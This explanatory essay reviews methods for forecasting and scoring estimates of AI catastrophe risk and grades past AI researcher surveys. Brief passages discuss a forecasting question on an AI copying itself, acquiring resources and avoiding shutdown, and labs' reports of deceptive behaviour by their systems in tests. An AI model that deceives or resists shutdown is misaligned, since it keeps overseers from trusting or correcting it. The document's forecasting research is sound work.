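If two people with coherent forecasts agree on how likely an event is, they can't expect its outcome to bring their estimates of the long-term risk closer on average. A convergent crux therefore has to be a near-term question on which their forecasts already differ, so they will also receive different scores when it resolves.

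*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a search for such questions conducted in April and May 2023. The search was an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views agree in advance on what evidence should move each side. The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had each put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and effective altruists recommended most of the eleven worried participants. The long-term question covered either extinction or a collapse of population or economic output lasting at least a million years.

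Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, summarised that person's views and suggested possible cruxes. Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes in total. Staff turned the most promising into 33 questions for participants to forecast in ten minutes each, then chose four for about an hour's work each.

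The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The debate contributed little even to this small convergence. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

The strongest convergent crux was whether METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments about such abilities but said a demonstration would make them more worried. The worried group said they would be less worried if several more years of progress passed without such a finding. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer should narrow the gap from 22.7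 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

That is very little for the best of 250 ideas, but the Forecasting Research Institute points out that it isn't surprising. If a single question could remove much of a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already. The questions were somewhat more useful to individuals. At least half the participants in each group had some question worth at least 5% to 10% of their maximum value of information. For a worried participant who puts the risk at 25%, that is equivalent to a question about an event with a 20% chance of happening, which would lower the estimate to 6.2% if it happened and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't.

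The two groups mostly wanted to know different things. The worried group's best questions were about alignment research, and the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI progress were weak cruxes for both. Both groups would learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. Learning from peers may be sensible if they have seen new evidence, but their opinions make a poor question for this purpose because a whole group could change its mind without any outside event to justify it.

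The participants' longer-run forecasts help explain why events before 2030 counted for so little. Both groups expected AI to surpass people at most economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried group. They also gave similar probabilities, 30% and 40% respectively, to a set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years. But they disagreed widely about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median estimate was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Someone who expects that change in 2450 would see little that happens by 2030 as a sign that it is imminent.

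### Forecasts that assume faster AI research

Organisers can also specify a development in AI and ask forecasters what would follow from it. In a 2025 pilot, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters what would happen if AI began to automate AI research. With such questions, organisers can separate disagreement about whether progress will speed up from disagreement about whether faster progress would be dangerous.

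The pilot used "effective compute" as its measure of progress. If a new model uses twice as much computing power as an old one, and better algorithms make each unit of computing twice as productive, effective compute has grown fourfold. Participants gave the probability that, before 2029, effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would be a threefold acceleration.

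| Condition | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |

The condition removed most of the gap, and nearly all of the movement came from the superforecasters. By contrast, a test that nearly everyone expects AI to pass has little value of information. Both groups said they would learn little if AI beat people at RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, because many of them already expected that by 2027.

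The two groups still disagreed about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. For each event, the superforecasters' median was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%. When both groups assumed a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration, their estimates rose by similar factors. That leaves the ratio between them about the same and can widen the gap in percentage points. If 18% and 0.5% both double, for example, the gap grows from 17.5 points to 35.

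The two groups may have been imagining different things, so we can't conclude that their underlying disagreement is about how society copes with fast progress. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AI had reached human level across the board, while the superforecasters were split on this. The acceleration is also hard to measure, since its definition relies on a hypothetical panel of experts to decide when two very different models are equally capable. There were 18 participants, and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude, so the medians could easily change in a larger survey.

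### What a tree commits a researcher to

A researcher who fills in a tree says in advance how her estimate will change in response to news. In the worked example, she says it will be 20% if the indicator happens and 5.7% if it doesn't. When the indicator resolves, someone can ask for her estimate again and compare it with the one she predicted. The "no" branch deserves as much attention as the "yes" branch, because people who warn of a danger rarely announce that they have become less worried after a quiet few years.

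Several indicators can occur together, so a full tree needs an estimate for every combination. McCaslin and colleagues asked the superforecasters about all 16 combinations of answers to four top questions, and seven replied. Their average estimate of extinction risk had risen to 0.94%, from 0.25% in the earlier survey, mainly because one person had moved from 1% to 4.2%. Their combined estimate would be 10.7 times as high if all four warning signs appeared and about 0.3 times as high if none did.

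Other news makes the comparison harder. One worried participant in the adversarial collaboration went from 60% to 30% within two months, partly because of the public response to AI risk, which was not one of the indicators. If an indicator had happened in the same months, the two effects could have cancelled out, making the participant look stubborn. Asking for estimates just before and just after an indicator resolves would reduce this problem. But many indicators become likely or unlikely gradually, so people may have done most of their updating before the official date. An organiser should probably ask every few months and have people explain each change.

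A researcher shows that the tree described her thinking by changing her risk estimate as she said she would. If she doesn't, and can't point to other news that explains why, critics have good reason to doubt either her original estimate or her new one.

Anyone can now make such commitments in public. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) invites forecasts on the extinction question, on four of the leading indicators, and on how likely extinction would be if each indicator did or did not occur.

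Most questions from both studies close in 2030 or later, so few forecasts can be checked yet. The earliest of the 75 questions closes at the end of 2026 and is about AI systems that write academic reviews and commercial apps by themselves. It was not part of the careful round, so only one-minute guesses can be compared with the outcome.

However, a question can resolve "yes" before its deadline, and at least one of them arguably has. The superforecasters gave this question, about deceptive AI, a 32% chance of resolving "yes", and the experts gave it 66%. Its short summary describes a costly incident after which investigators find that a leading lab's system behaved deceptively. But the full criteria list three ways to resolve "yes", and the third requires only that a top lab publicly report deceptive behaviour by one of its own state-of-the-art systems. Leading labs have since published such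 reports, many about behaviour in tests that harmed nobody.

On a literal reading, the experts' forecast was better. The superforecasters had also said that a "yes" would make their estimates of extinction risk 3.2 times as high on average, compared with 1.1 times for the experts. Some of them might now reasonably object that a lab's report on a test isn't the warning they had in mind. The institute could ask them again, as it has since done in a biology study where one of the conditions came true.

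## Scoring an estimate before the outcome is known

Several methods score an estimate before any question resolves by comparing it with other people's forecasts or with the same person's other forecasts. They produce a result within days, so a sponsor can pay forecasters without waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens. But a person's forecasts can match other people's, or be consistent with each other, and still be wrong, so how much a good score means depends on assumptions that are hard to check for AI risk.

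### Predicting another group's answers

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing skilled forecasters into two groups that can't communicate. Each forecaster predicts the other group's median and earns more the closer the prediction is. A forecaster who knows only that the other group is careful and well informed has little to go on except the question itself, so her best guess at that group's median should be her best guess at the truth.

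This reasoning can fail. In an example from the paper, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each outcome is stable because nobody gains by being the only one to change. The low-effort answers stop being stable if everyone knows that at least one of the three always does the work, and expects careful people to arrive at the same number. The second condition looks doubtful for AI extinction, since the experts and superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament argued for months without converging.

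Forecasters may also know something the other group doesn't. Karger and colleagues reply that large groups miss very little. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A larger group therefore helps with obscure facts. But people who disagree about AI risk have mostly read the same arguments and weigh them differently, which a larger group doesn't change.

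The method therefore gives people in a minority worse scores even when they are right. Suppose a researcher believes the risk is 10% and expects the other group's median to be 0.4%. If she reports 10%, she expects a squared error of 0.096², or about 0.009, and she gets the same bad score as someone who says 10% for no good reason. If she reports 0.4%, she expects no error, but her real estimate goes unrecorded.

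Karger and colleagues tested the method on ordinary questions in June 2021. They asked 1,284 people recruited online for ten forecasts about the end of that month, such as COVID-19 cases, the oil price and the temperature in Sydney. One randomly chosen group competed for prizes based on the actual outcomes. Another competed to come closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group could win prizes only by lottery. The table gives each group's median error in standard deviations from the control group's average, with lower values being better.

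| Group | Error of best guesses | Error across the whole range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored on outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored on closeness to superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |

For best guesses, the two scored groups did equally well. The right-hand column also includes the values that people gave the outcome only a 5% or 25% chance of falling below or exceeding, and on this measure the group scored on outcomes did somewhat better (p = 0.03). This is a small reason for caution in applying the result to AI risk, where the extremes matter most. The superforecasters' best guesses were also more accurate than any other group's, so participants who tried to match the panel were aiming close to the truth. Nobody knows whether any panel's forecasts of extinction are close to the truth.

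A second study shows how forecasters can agree and be wrong. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters predicted American COVID-19 deaths under 13 different policies. The teams ranked the policies very similarly (a correlation of 0.83). Their combined median for deaths in 2020 without any new policy was 280,000, but the actual figure was almost 379,000. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September. A forecaster close to the other team's median would have received a good reciprocal score for an estimate that was much too low.

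Afterwards, 19 participants answered an anonymous survey, and seven said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief. They estimated the average difference at only 15%. The difference could be much larger on a question where opinions differ by a factor of a hundred.

### The tournament's best predictors of others

The tournament avoided some of this distortion by asking participants separately for their own estimates and for their predictions of what others would say. A worried researcher could then state her real estimate and still earn a reward for predicting that most people would disagree. But the reward then measures how well she predicts others, as a proxy for her general forecasting skill, and doesn't directly measure how good her own estimate is.

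*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) reports how participants' estimates of the risk of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, varied with this skill.

| Group | Best fifth at predicting others | Worst fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.4% | 7% |
| Experts | 1.1% | 32% |

Clancy takes this as one reason to trust the lower estimates. People who can predict their opponents' answers probably understand their opponents' arguments, and those people still considered extinction unlikely.

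Clancy also suspects that the participants most worried about AI are pessimistic in general. The third of participants most concerned about AI gave a 0.14% chance that a natural disaster such as an asteroid or a supervolcano would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The least concerned third gave 0.01%. Views about AI should have little bearing on asteroids, so one side seems to have a general bias. Clancy thinks the pessimists are more likely to be biased, because people who worry about catastrophes tend to become experts on them, while forecasting tournaments correct superforecasters who are too optimistic. He gives about a 75% chance that we should believe the superforecasters, though his report is about biological risks. Another explanation is that some people rarely give probabilities below 0.1%, and so look pessimistic about all rare events.

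The figures in the table could also arise without any difference in judgment. Suppose all participants assume that others think as they do. If the median is about 1%, a person whose own estimate is 1% will predict it well, and a person whose estimate is 30% will predict it badly, even if the true risk is 30%. People with low estimates have a further advantage if the organisers measure errors in percentage points. With a median of 1%, someone who believes 0.01% misses by less than one point, while someone who believes 30% misses by 29 points.

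Karger and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other people's forecasts, which suggests that participants did project their own views. This also fits Clancy's reading, since misjudging one's opponents may be a sign of poor judgment. But closeness to the consensus can explain at least part of the pattern by itself, so the table is weak evidence about the true risk.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing participants who gave similar risk estimates but differed in how well they predicted others. If the better predictors are also more accurate on questions that resolve, their skill reflects more than closeness to the consensus. The Forecasting Research Institute says it is still testing whether predicting others well is an early sign of long-range reliability. It also found that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress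 on questions that resolved by mid-2025, so the consensus was a poor guide on those questions. A commenter on the tournament's announcement said that several forecasters with excellent records elsewhere, including the group Samotsvety, give higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster, though he admitted that this was a very small sample.

### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

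Drazen Prelec proposed a method in 2004 that is kinder to minorities, which he called the Bayesian truth serum. Respondents choose an answer and also predict what share of people will choose each answer. They earn points for accurate predictions, and they earn more if their own answer turns out to be more common than people predicted. For an answer that a share *x* of people give, when the average prediction was *y*, the second reward is ln(x/y). (The average is a geometric mean.)

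Suppose a survey asks researchers whether the risk of extinction from AI is at least 1%. Everyone predicts that 20% will say yes, and 30% do. Those who said yes score ln(0.30/0.20) ≈ 0.41, and those who said no score ln(0.70/0.80) ≈ −0.13. The minority scores higher because its answer was more common than predicted.

Respondents have a reason to be honest if they treat their own opinion as slight evidence of what others think. A researcher who believes the risk is above 1% should then expect that view to be a little more common than the average person predicts, so she expects her true answer to score highest. Prelec proved that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. The result holds only with many respondents who start from the same assumptions and differ only in what they have since learned. According to Karger and colleagues, a later study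 by Frank and others found that the method made people more honest in online surveys.

The method would probably work less well on AI researchers, because they can already learn from surveys what their colleagues think. AI Impacts has published the share of respondents who give at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similarly bad outcome. If everyone predicts that share and the new answers match it, every answer scores ln 1 = 0, and answering honestly no longer gives a higher score. The method also rewards sincere opinions whether or not they are true, so a mistake that is more widespread than people realise will score well.

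Prelec and two colleagues later used surprising popularity to look for the right answer itself. Many people think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Those who know it is Harrisburg also know that many others get it wrong, so the answer "Philadelphia is not the capital" is more common than people predicted. The method depends on the informed minority knowing that it is a minority. The strongest believers in AI risk overestimated how much others shared their concern, which is some evidence against treating them as such a minority. However, they could have misjudged their colleagues' views and still been right about the risk.

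### Scoring against a crowd or a later forecaster

Proxy scoring, which Witkowski and colleagues introduced in 2017, replaces the unknown outcome with an estimate of its probability, such as the average forecast of a crowd. If a researcher says *p* and the crowd says *z*, her penalty is (p − z)². Suppose the true probability is *q*, and the crowd is equally likely to be too high or too low, so that its estimates average out at *q*. Her expected penalty is then

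(p − q)² + the variance of z.

The ordinary Brier penalty has the same first term plus q(1 − q), so on average both methods give the same difference between two forecasters' penalties.

For rare events, a crowd estimate can be much less noisy than the outcome. If an event's true probability is 1%, its outcome has a variance of 0.0099, while crowd estimates that typically miss by one percentage point have a variance of 0.0001. Separating two forecasters would therefore take only about a hundredth as many questions if they were scored against the crowd. In data from a geopolitical tournament, Witkowski and colleagues found that such proxy scores could be competitive with scores based on outcomes when there were few questions.

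Scoring estimates against a crowd's forecast depends on the crowd having no consistent bias. If the crowd says 0.4% on a group of questions where the true chance is 3%, a researcher who says 3% will score worse than one who says 0.4%, and adding questions will only make the wrong result look more certain. Checking for such a bias on AI catastrophes would require the outcomes that the method is supposed to replace.

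*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes scoring people against a later forecaster who has more information. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast, the market has a small fixed chance of closing. If that chance is 1%, the market will have 100 forecasters on average. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee, and everyone else earns money for bringing the forecast closer to the final one.

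Suppose the current forecast of a catastrophe is 2%, and a researcher raises it to 5%. If the final forecast is 6%, she earns

0.06 × ln(0.05/0.02) + 0.94 × ln(0.95/0.98) ≈ 0.026.

If it is 1%, the same formula with weights of 0.01 and 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.022. Unlike a forecaster under reciprocal scoring, she can persuade the people who will determine her score, because they see her forecast before making their own.

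That also gives her a reason to mislead them. Srinivasan and colleagues describe a forecaster whose information points to 49%, but who could just as well have received information pointing to 99%. If she claims 99%, a next forecaster who knows little will believe her and also say about 99%. Under a simple rule that rewards agreement, her score improves from −0.693 to −0.055, because two forecasters who agree near certainty score better than two who agree near 50%. On an extinction question, it would presumably be easiest to push others toward 0%.

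The flat fee is meant to prevent this by ensuring that the final forecaster has seen several independent pieces of information that came after any scored forecast. One person's lie then hardly affects the result, and with enough such information, honesty is an equilibrium. Everyone repeating the same meaningless number can also be an equilibrium, but it pays nothing because nobody improves on the previous forecast.

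The proof assumes that everyone is perfectly rational and starts from the same prior beliefs, and that their information is independent once the true answer is fixed. AI researchers break at least two of these assumptions, because they start from very different views of how technology affects society, and their information overlaps when they read the same papers and follow the same model releases. The method also requires later forecasters to know more than earlier ones. They may if AI systems become dangerous gradually and visibly, but before a sudden catastrophe they would have nothing new to learn from.

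Srinivasan and colleagues had not tested their market on people, and they say earlier experiments with related methods had mixed results. In *Self-Resolving Information Markets*, Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018) tested a simpler design, in which the price at a secret closing time determined the payments. They worried that traders would ignore the question and bet on what other traders would bet. But they also thought traders might take the question at face value, since it was the only thing they were all sure to have in common. Trading was much the same as in markets that paid according to real events. The experiment had only six participants, though, so it shows that such a market can work but provides little evidence of how often it will.

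In 2022, Karger and colleagues advised treating scores based on other people's judgments "warily". They suggested asking forecasters to answer every long-run question and also predict other forecasters' answers, and trusting the scores for those predictions only if they reduce random variation or bias, or help to predict things that can be measured.

### Checking whether the numbers fit together

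A researcher's estimates can also contradict each other, which shows that at least one is wrong, whatever other people think. This happens if she gives a higher probability to an AI catastrophe by 2050 than to one by 2100, or to extinction caused by AI than to extinction from any cause.

Contradictions like these worsen a forecaster's score whatever happens. Suppose a researcher gives a catastrophe a 10% chance by 2050 and a 6% chance by 2100. The table compares her total Brier penalty on the two questions with that of someone who says 8% to both.

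| What happens | 10% and 6% | 8% and 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 1.6936 | 1.6928 |
| Catastrophe between 2050 and 2100 | 0.8936 | 0.8528 |
| No catastrophe by 2100 | 0.0136 | 0.0128 |

The consistent forecaster does better in every row, so we already know that the first pair of estimates is worse. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that for any contradictory set of probabilities, some consistent set gets a lower Brier penalty however the questions resolve.

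Conditional estimates must also be consistent with one another. An invented tree from Karger and colleagues begins with a 50% chance that AI becomes strong at software engineering by 2030. The next question is whether the world economy will grow by more than 15% a year by 2045, and the tree ends with the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070.

| AI strong at software by 2030? | Growth above 15% by 2045? | Chance of this combination | Risk of catastrophe |
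|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 22.5% | 20% |
| Yes | No | 27.5% | 8% |
| No | Yes | 5% | 5% |
| No | No | 45% | 1% |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives 7.4%. Anyone who accepts all these numbers but puts the overall risk at 2% has to change something, but can't tell what from the arithmetic alone. The 2% might be a careless guess, or the tree's estimate of the danger from fast growth might be too high.

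These checks work only on one person's answers. A group's medians can contradict each other even if every member is consistent, because a different person may supply the median for each question. So a weighted average of the LEAP panel's median risks under slow and rapid AI progress doesn't have to equal any overall median. The panel's answers about which scenario its members will choose can't serve as the weights, because they are vote shares.

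A single inconsistency may come from a typo or rounding. Repeated inconsistencies are more serious, especially if they remain after being pointed out, because they suggest that the researcher's numbers don't come from a stable view of the future. Consistency shows much less, since the worried researcher at 10% and the sceptic at 0.1% can both give consistent estimates for every date and condition. If the survey software warns participants about contradictions, consistent answers may show only that they followed instructions.

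### How much an estimate should move

The rule that possible future estimates must average out at the present one, which applies to conditional trees, also leads to a test of how people change their minds. Augenblick and Rabin published it in 2021. Suppose a forecaster's estimate is *p* now and will be *p′* after some news. Since *p′* has to average *p*, the expected squared change is

E[(p′ − p)²] = E[p′²] − p².

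A common measure of uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at certainty. Its expected fall is

p − p² − E[p′] + E[p′²] = E[p′²] − p²,

which is the same amount. A rational forecaster can change her mind a lot, but on average she has to become correspondingly more certain. Someone whose estimates keep swinging without getting closer to 0% or 100% is probably overreacting to news.

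Suppose a researcher's estimate of extinction risk goes from 10% to 20%, then to 5%, and finally to 15%.

| Change | Squared change | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 0.0100 | −0.0700 |
| 20% to 5% | 0.0225 | 0.1125 |
| 5% to 15% | 0.0100 | −0.0800 |
| Total | 0.0425 | −0.0375 |

Her estimates have moved by 0.0425 in total, while her uncertainty has risen by 0.0375. Movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is therefore 0.08. This should average zero for a rational forecaster, so she appears to be overreacting.

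But a rational forecaster can easily get the same result. Suppose she starts at 10% and is about to hear news that will move her to 20% or 0% with equal probability. Her squared change is 0.01 either way. If she moves to 20%, her uncertainty rises by 0.07, so her squared change minus the fall in uncertainty is 0.01 − (−0.07) = 0.08. If she moves to 0%, her uncertainty falls by 0.09, and the difference is 0.01 − 0.09 = −0.08. The two differences average zero, as they should for a rational forecaster, but half the time she looks as excitable as the researcher in the table.

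For a single change from p to p′, the difference is (p′ − p)(1 − 2p). When p is below 50%, the test therefore counts every rise as overreaction and every fall as underreaction. A researcher who became more worried because AI really had become more dangerous would fail the test, so a single sequence proves little. Someone who has said 10% for 20 years, regardless of the news, would pass with a difference of exactly zero.

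The test becomes useful when an organiser can average over many sequences, because good and bad news should then balance out. With 100 independent sequences like the one-step example, rational forecasters' average difference would typically be within 0.008 of zero. But a hundred AI researchers' estimates of extinction risk wouldn't be independent, because the researchers all react to the same news. Following each researcher's estimates on many unrelated questions would be better.

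The LEAP panel has begun to collect such revisions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters gave probabilities in the summer of 2025 and again in April or May 2026 for how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040. They used a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10.

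| Group | Average level expected in 2025 | In 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |

Everyone on the panel saw roughly the same nine months of AI progress, so these increases may be a reasonable response to one surprise, and they don't show that anyone was irrational in 2025. If the averages keep rising in later surveys, that explanation becomes less convincing, because forecasters who can see that they always revise upwards should raise their estimates in advance.

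Individual panelists moved more than the averages suggest. After seeing the same events, about 15% of them raised their expected level by more than one, and 11% lowered it by more than one. The test of belief movement also works for an expected level: the average squared change should match the average fall in the variance of each person's forecast. Since 26% of panelists moved by more than one level, the average squared change was more than 0.26. To match a fall in variance of that size, someone whose forecast had a standard deviation of one level in 2025 would have to narrow it to about 0.86.

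The institute could check this from each panelist's probabilities. If their forecasts didn't narrow that much, one explanation is that the panelists overreacted. Another is that some forgot their old answers and guessed again, which adds movement unrelated to news. Asking a random subset of the panel the same question again after two weeks would show how much of the movement is such noise.

The panel's revisions can also be used to score earlier estimates roughly against a later forecaster's. The superforecasters' average in 2026, 7.89, almost exactly matched the experts' 2025 figure. If the superforecasters of 2026 are the better-informed judges, the experts' earlier answer was the better one. But both groups may still be wrong about 2040, and the scale measures how important AI will be, not whether it will be dangerous.

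## How researchers' forecasts of AI capabilities have turned out

Many of researchers' past forecasts about AI capabilities can now be checked. The earliest large set comes from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), which asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do tasks such as folding laundry, playing poker and proving theorems. Levermore (2023) graded 32 of these forecasts six and a half years later, in what seems to be the only attempt to fully score an AI researcher survey.

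### Scoring the 2016 survey

For each task, the survey produced three median dates, by which researchers thought the task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The survey's definition of "feasible" allows labs a year to build a system, and Levermore could see only what they had made public. He therefore gave labs that year, using forecasts for the first five and a half years and checking whether anyone had publicly done the task by February 2023.

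He rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability in the survey. For example, researchers gave simple Python programming a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten, so he counted it as 10%. Tasks with less than a 10% chance also count as 10% here.

| Probability counted | Tasks | Judged reached | Share reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 43% |
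| 90% | 1 | 1 | 100% |

This gives a Brier score of

(18 × 0.1² + 6 × 0.9² + 7 × 0.5² + 1 × 0.1²) / 32 = 6.80/32 ≈ 0.21.

Levermore roughly estimated that the researchers had expected about nine tasks to be feasible by then. He judged that ten were feasible, though he thought the right count could be from 7 to 15.

Levermore calls the experts "in general pretty accurate", since always saying 50% would score 0.25 and picking probabilities at random would score 0.33. But someone who gave every task the overall rate, 10 in 32, would have scored 0.215, about the same as the researchers. Matching that score is still respectable, because nobody knew the overall rate in 2016, but it suggests that the researchers judged the overall pace well and knew much less about which tasks would come first. Rounding doesn't explain the result, because drawing straight lines between the three dates for each task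 gives 0.216.

Levermore checked whether the researchers knew the pace and the order of progress. If every forecast date had been nearer or further away by a factor of 1.2 or 1.5, they would have scored between 0.24 and 0.29, which supports their sense of the pace. To test the order, he shuffled the forecasts among the tasks once, and the score worsened to 0.31. That was worse than the average of 0.27 across all possible shuffles, and about one in nine shuffles would score at least as well as the real forecasts.

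The result also depends on a few debatable judgments. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded the same list and decided that AI could write a good high-school history essay by 2023, while Levermore decided that it could not. Changing Levermore's answer to match Alexander's worsens the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.24. Levermore also decided that AI could explain its moves in computer games, and changing that answer would improve the score to 0.19.

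The Python task shows why graders disagree. It required a system to write simple algorithms such as quicksort, "given only" a definition of a sorted list and some examples of sorting. Quicksort probably appears thousands of times in a language model's training data, so the model qualifies only if "given" refers to the request and not to training, which the survey didn't specify.

The ten successes weren't independent either. According to Alexander, the judges he relied on credited ChatGPT, released in late 2022, with reaching five milestones at once. If Levermore had graded the survey half a year earlier, he might have found about half as many successes and concluded that the researchers were too optimistic.

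The 0.21 is a score for the group's median forecasts, not for any individual. Participants in 2016 received random subsets of the questions, so the medians for Python and laundry come from different people. Medians are also usually more accurate than most of the individuals behind them. Some of the 352 respondents may have been much better than 0.21, but they can't be identified from Levermore's grading.

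### Some milestones at the end of 2026

Levermore and Alexander stopped assessing the forecasts in 2023, and a few have since become easier to judge. The table gives the 2016 survey's dates for a 10% and a 50% chance of each capability, and the 50% date from the 2022 survey, which repeated the questions.

| Task | 10% date (2016) | 50% date (2016) | 50% date (2022) | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
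| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2031 | 2051 | 2027 | By late 2026, judging by harder results |
| Prove and generate theorems fit for top journals | 2026 | 2066 | 2037 | Proving, by late 2026; generating is less clear |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2019 | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2017 | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Fold laundry like a clothing store employee | 2018 | 2021 | 2027 | Not by early 2023 |
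| Beat the best humans at Angry Birds | 2018 | 2020 | 2024 | Not by early 2023 |

The Putnam is a competition for undergraduates, with hard problems whose solutions are known. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the equivalent for school students, in July 2025, and AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, unsolved since 1859, in November 2026. Given that proof, a leading lab could surely build a system to match the best undergraduates. The median forecast by researchers in 2016 was therefore about 25 years too late, and the task became feasible before even their 10% date.

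The theorem milestone is harder to score. In Grace and colleagues' full wording, AI must prove publishable theorems "routinely and autonomously", including "generating the theorems to prove". The Riemann hypothesis is far above the standard for a top journal, but Bernhard Riemann formulated it, so a strict judge could still want evidence that AI regularly finds its own theorems worth proving. Even so, the median forecast of 2066 now looks decades too late.

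AI reached the Python milestone five years before the date by which researchers gave it a 50% chance, and the poker milestone exactly on its 50% date. The 50% date for folding laundry has passed, but no published test seems to have settled whether a robot can fold as well *and as fast* as the median store employee, as the forecast question requires.

A full regrading would be worth doing now, because fifteen of the 32 tasks had a median of exactly ten years, which puts their 50% dates in 2026. Levermore judged that AI had already reached six of those fifteen by early 2023, and two more would mean that more than half came on time or early. A regrading would also show whether the pattern differs between software and robots, since the fifteen include software tasks, such as reading aloud like a voice actor and writing a song good enough for the US Top 40, and robot tasks, such as assembling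 any LEGO set and winning a 5-kilometre street race on two legs.

### The surveys of 2022 and 2023

When Grace and colleagues repeated their 2016 survey, the answers looked worse. Of the 18 tasks they compared with 2016, 15 had later predicted dates in the newer surveys and three had earlier ones. Alexander compared the 2016 and 2022 medians for all 32 tasks and found that 27 had moved later and five earlier. The predicted date for poker moved from 2019 to 2027, even though a program called Pluribus had beaten top professionals in 2019.

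Besides poker, the 2022 respondents gave future dates for other tasks that AI had already done. By Alexander's grading, AI could sort unfamiliar objects into categories and write simple Python by 2021, but the median 2022 forecast for both was 2025. Grace and colleagues had kept old tasks on the list whether or not they thought AI had already achieved them. Respondents may have assumed that a question about the future couldn't be about something already done, and so interpreted the tasks as harder than intended.

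ChatGPT provides a check on that explanation. It came out about three months after the 2022 survey closed, so the five tasks it accomplished had not yet been achieved when people answered. The median forecasts for those tasks were four, five, five, nine and ten years. In all, Alexander counted nine tasks that AI achieved earlier than the 2022 respondents expected. For eight of them, the respondents had given less than a 10% chance of AI succeeding so early.

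He suspects that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds right for an easy, medium or hard problem, rather than predicting a date, and would choose the same number whenever anyone asked. If AI first manages a task in 2023, an answer of "six years" looks good if it was given in 2016 and bad if it was given in 2022. If nobody learned anything between the surveys, this habit would make every predicted date six years later, while forecasters with a fixed date in mind wouldn't change it. The median task's date moved by three years, halfway between the two. The fifteen tasks with a median of exactly ten years also fit his explanation, since it would be odd if so many different problems were really ten years away.

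That makes the good 2016 result look partly like luck. It doesn't show that individuals got worse at forecasting, because only about 6% of the 2022 respondents had taken part in 2016.

Respondents revised their forecasts in response to ChatGPT. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the predicted dates moved earlier for 21 of 32 tasks and later for the other 11, and the average date moved one year earlier. Forecasts for human-level AI (measured by tasks, not occupations) moved much further.

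| Survey | 10% chance of human-level AI | 50% chance of human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 |

The 50% date moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then by thirteen years in the 2023 survey. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the original two gave very similar answers to the rest, so the new venues don't explain the change. A revision that large could be a sensible response to a surprising year. But it also means that anyone who quoted "2060" in early 2023 as the field's considered view was relying on a forecast that researchers were about to change substantially. These dates can't be scored yet because they are still in the future.

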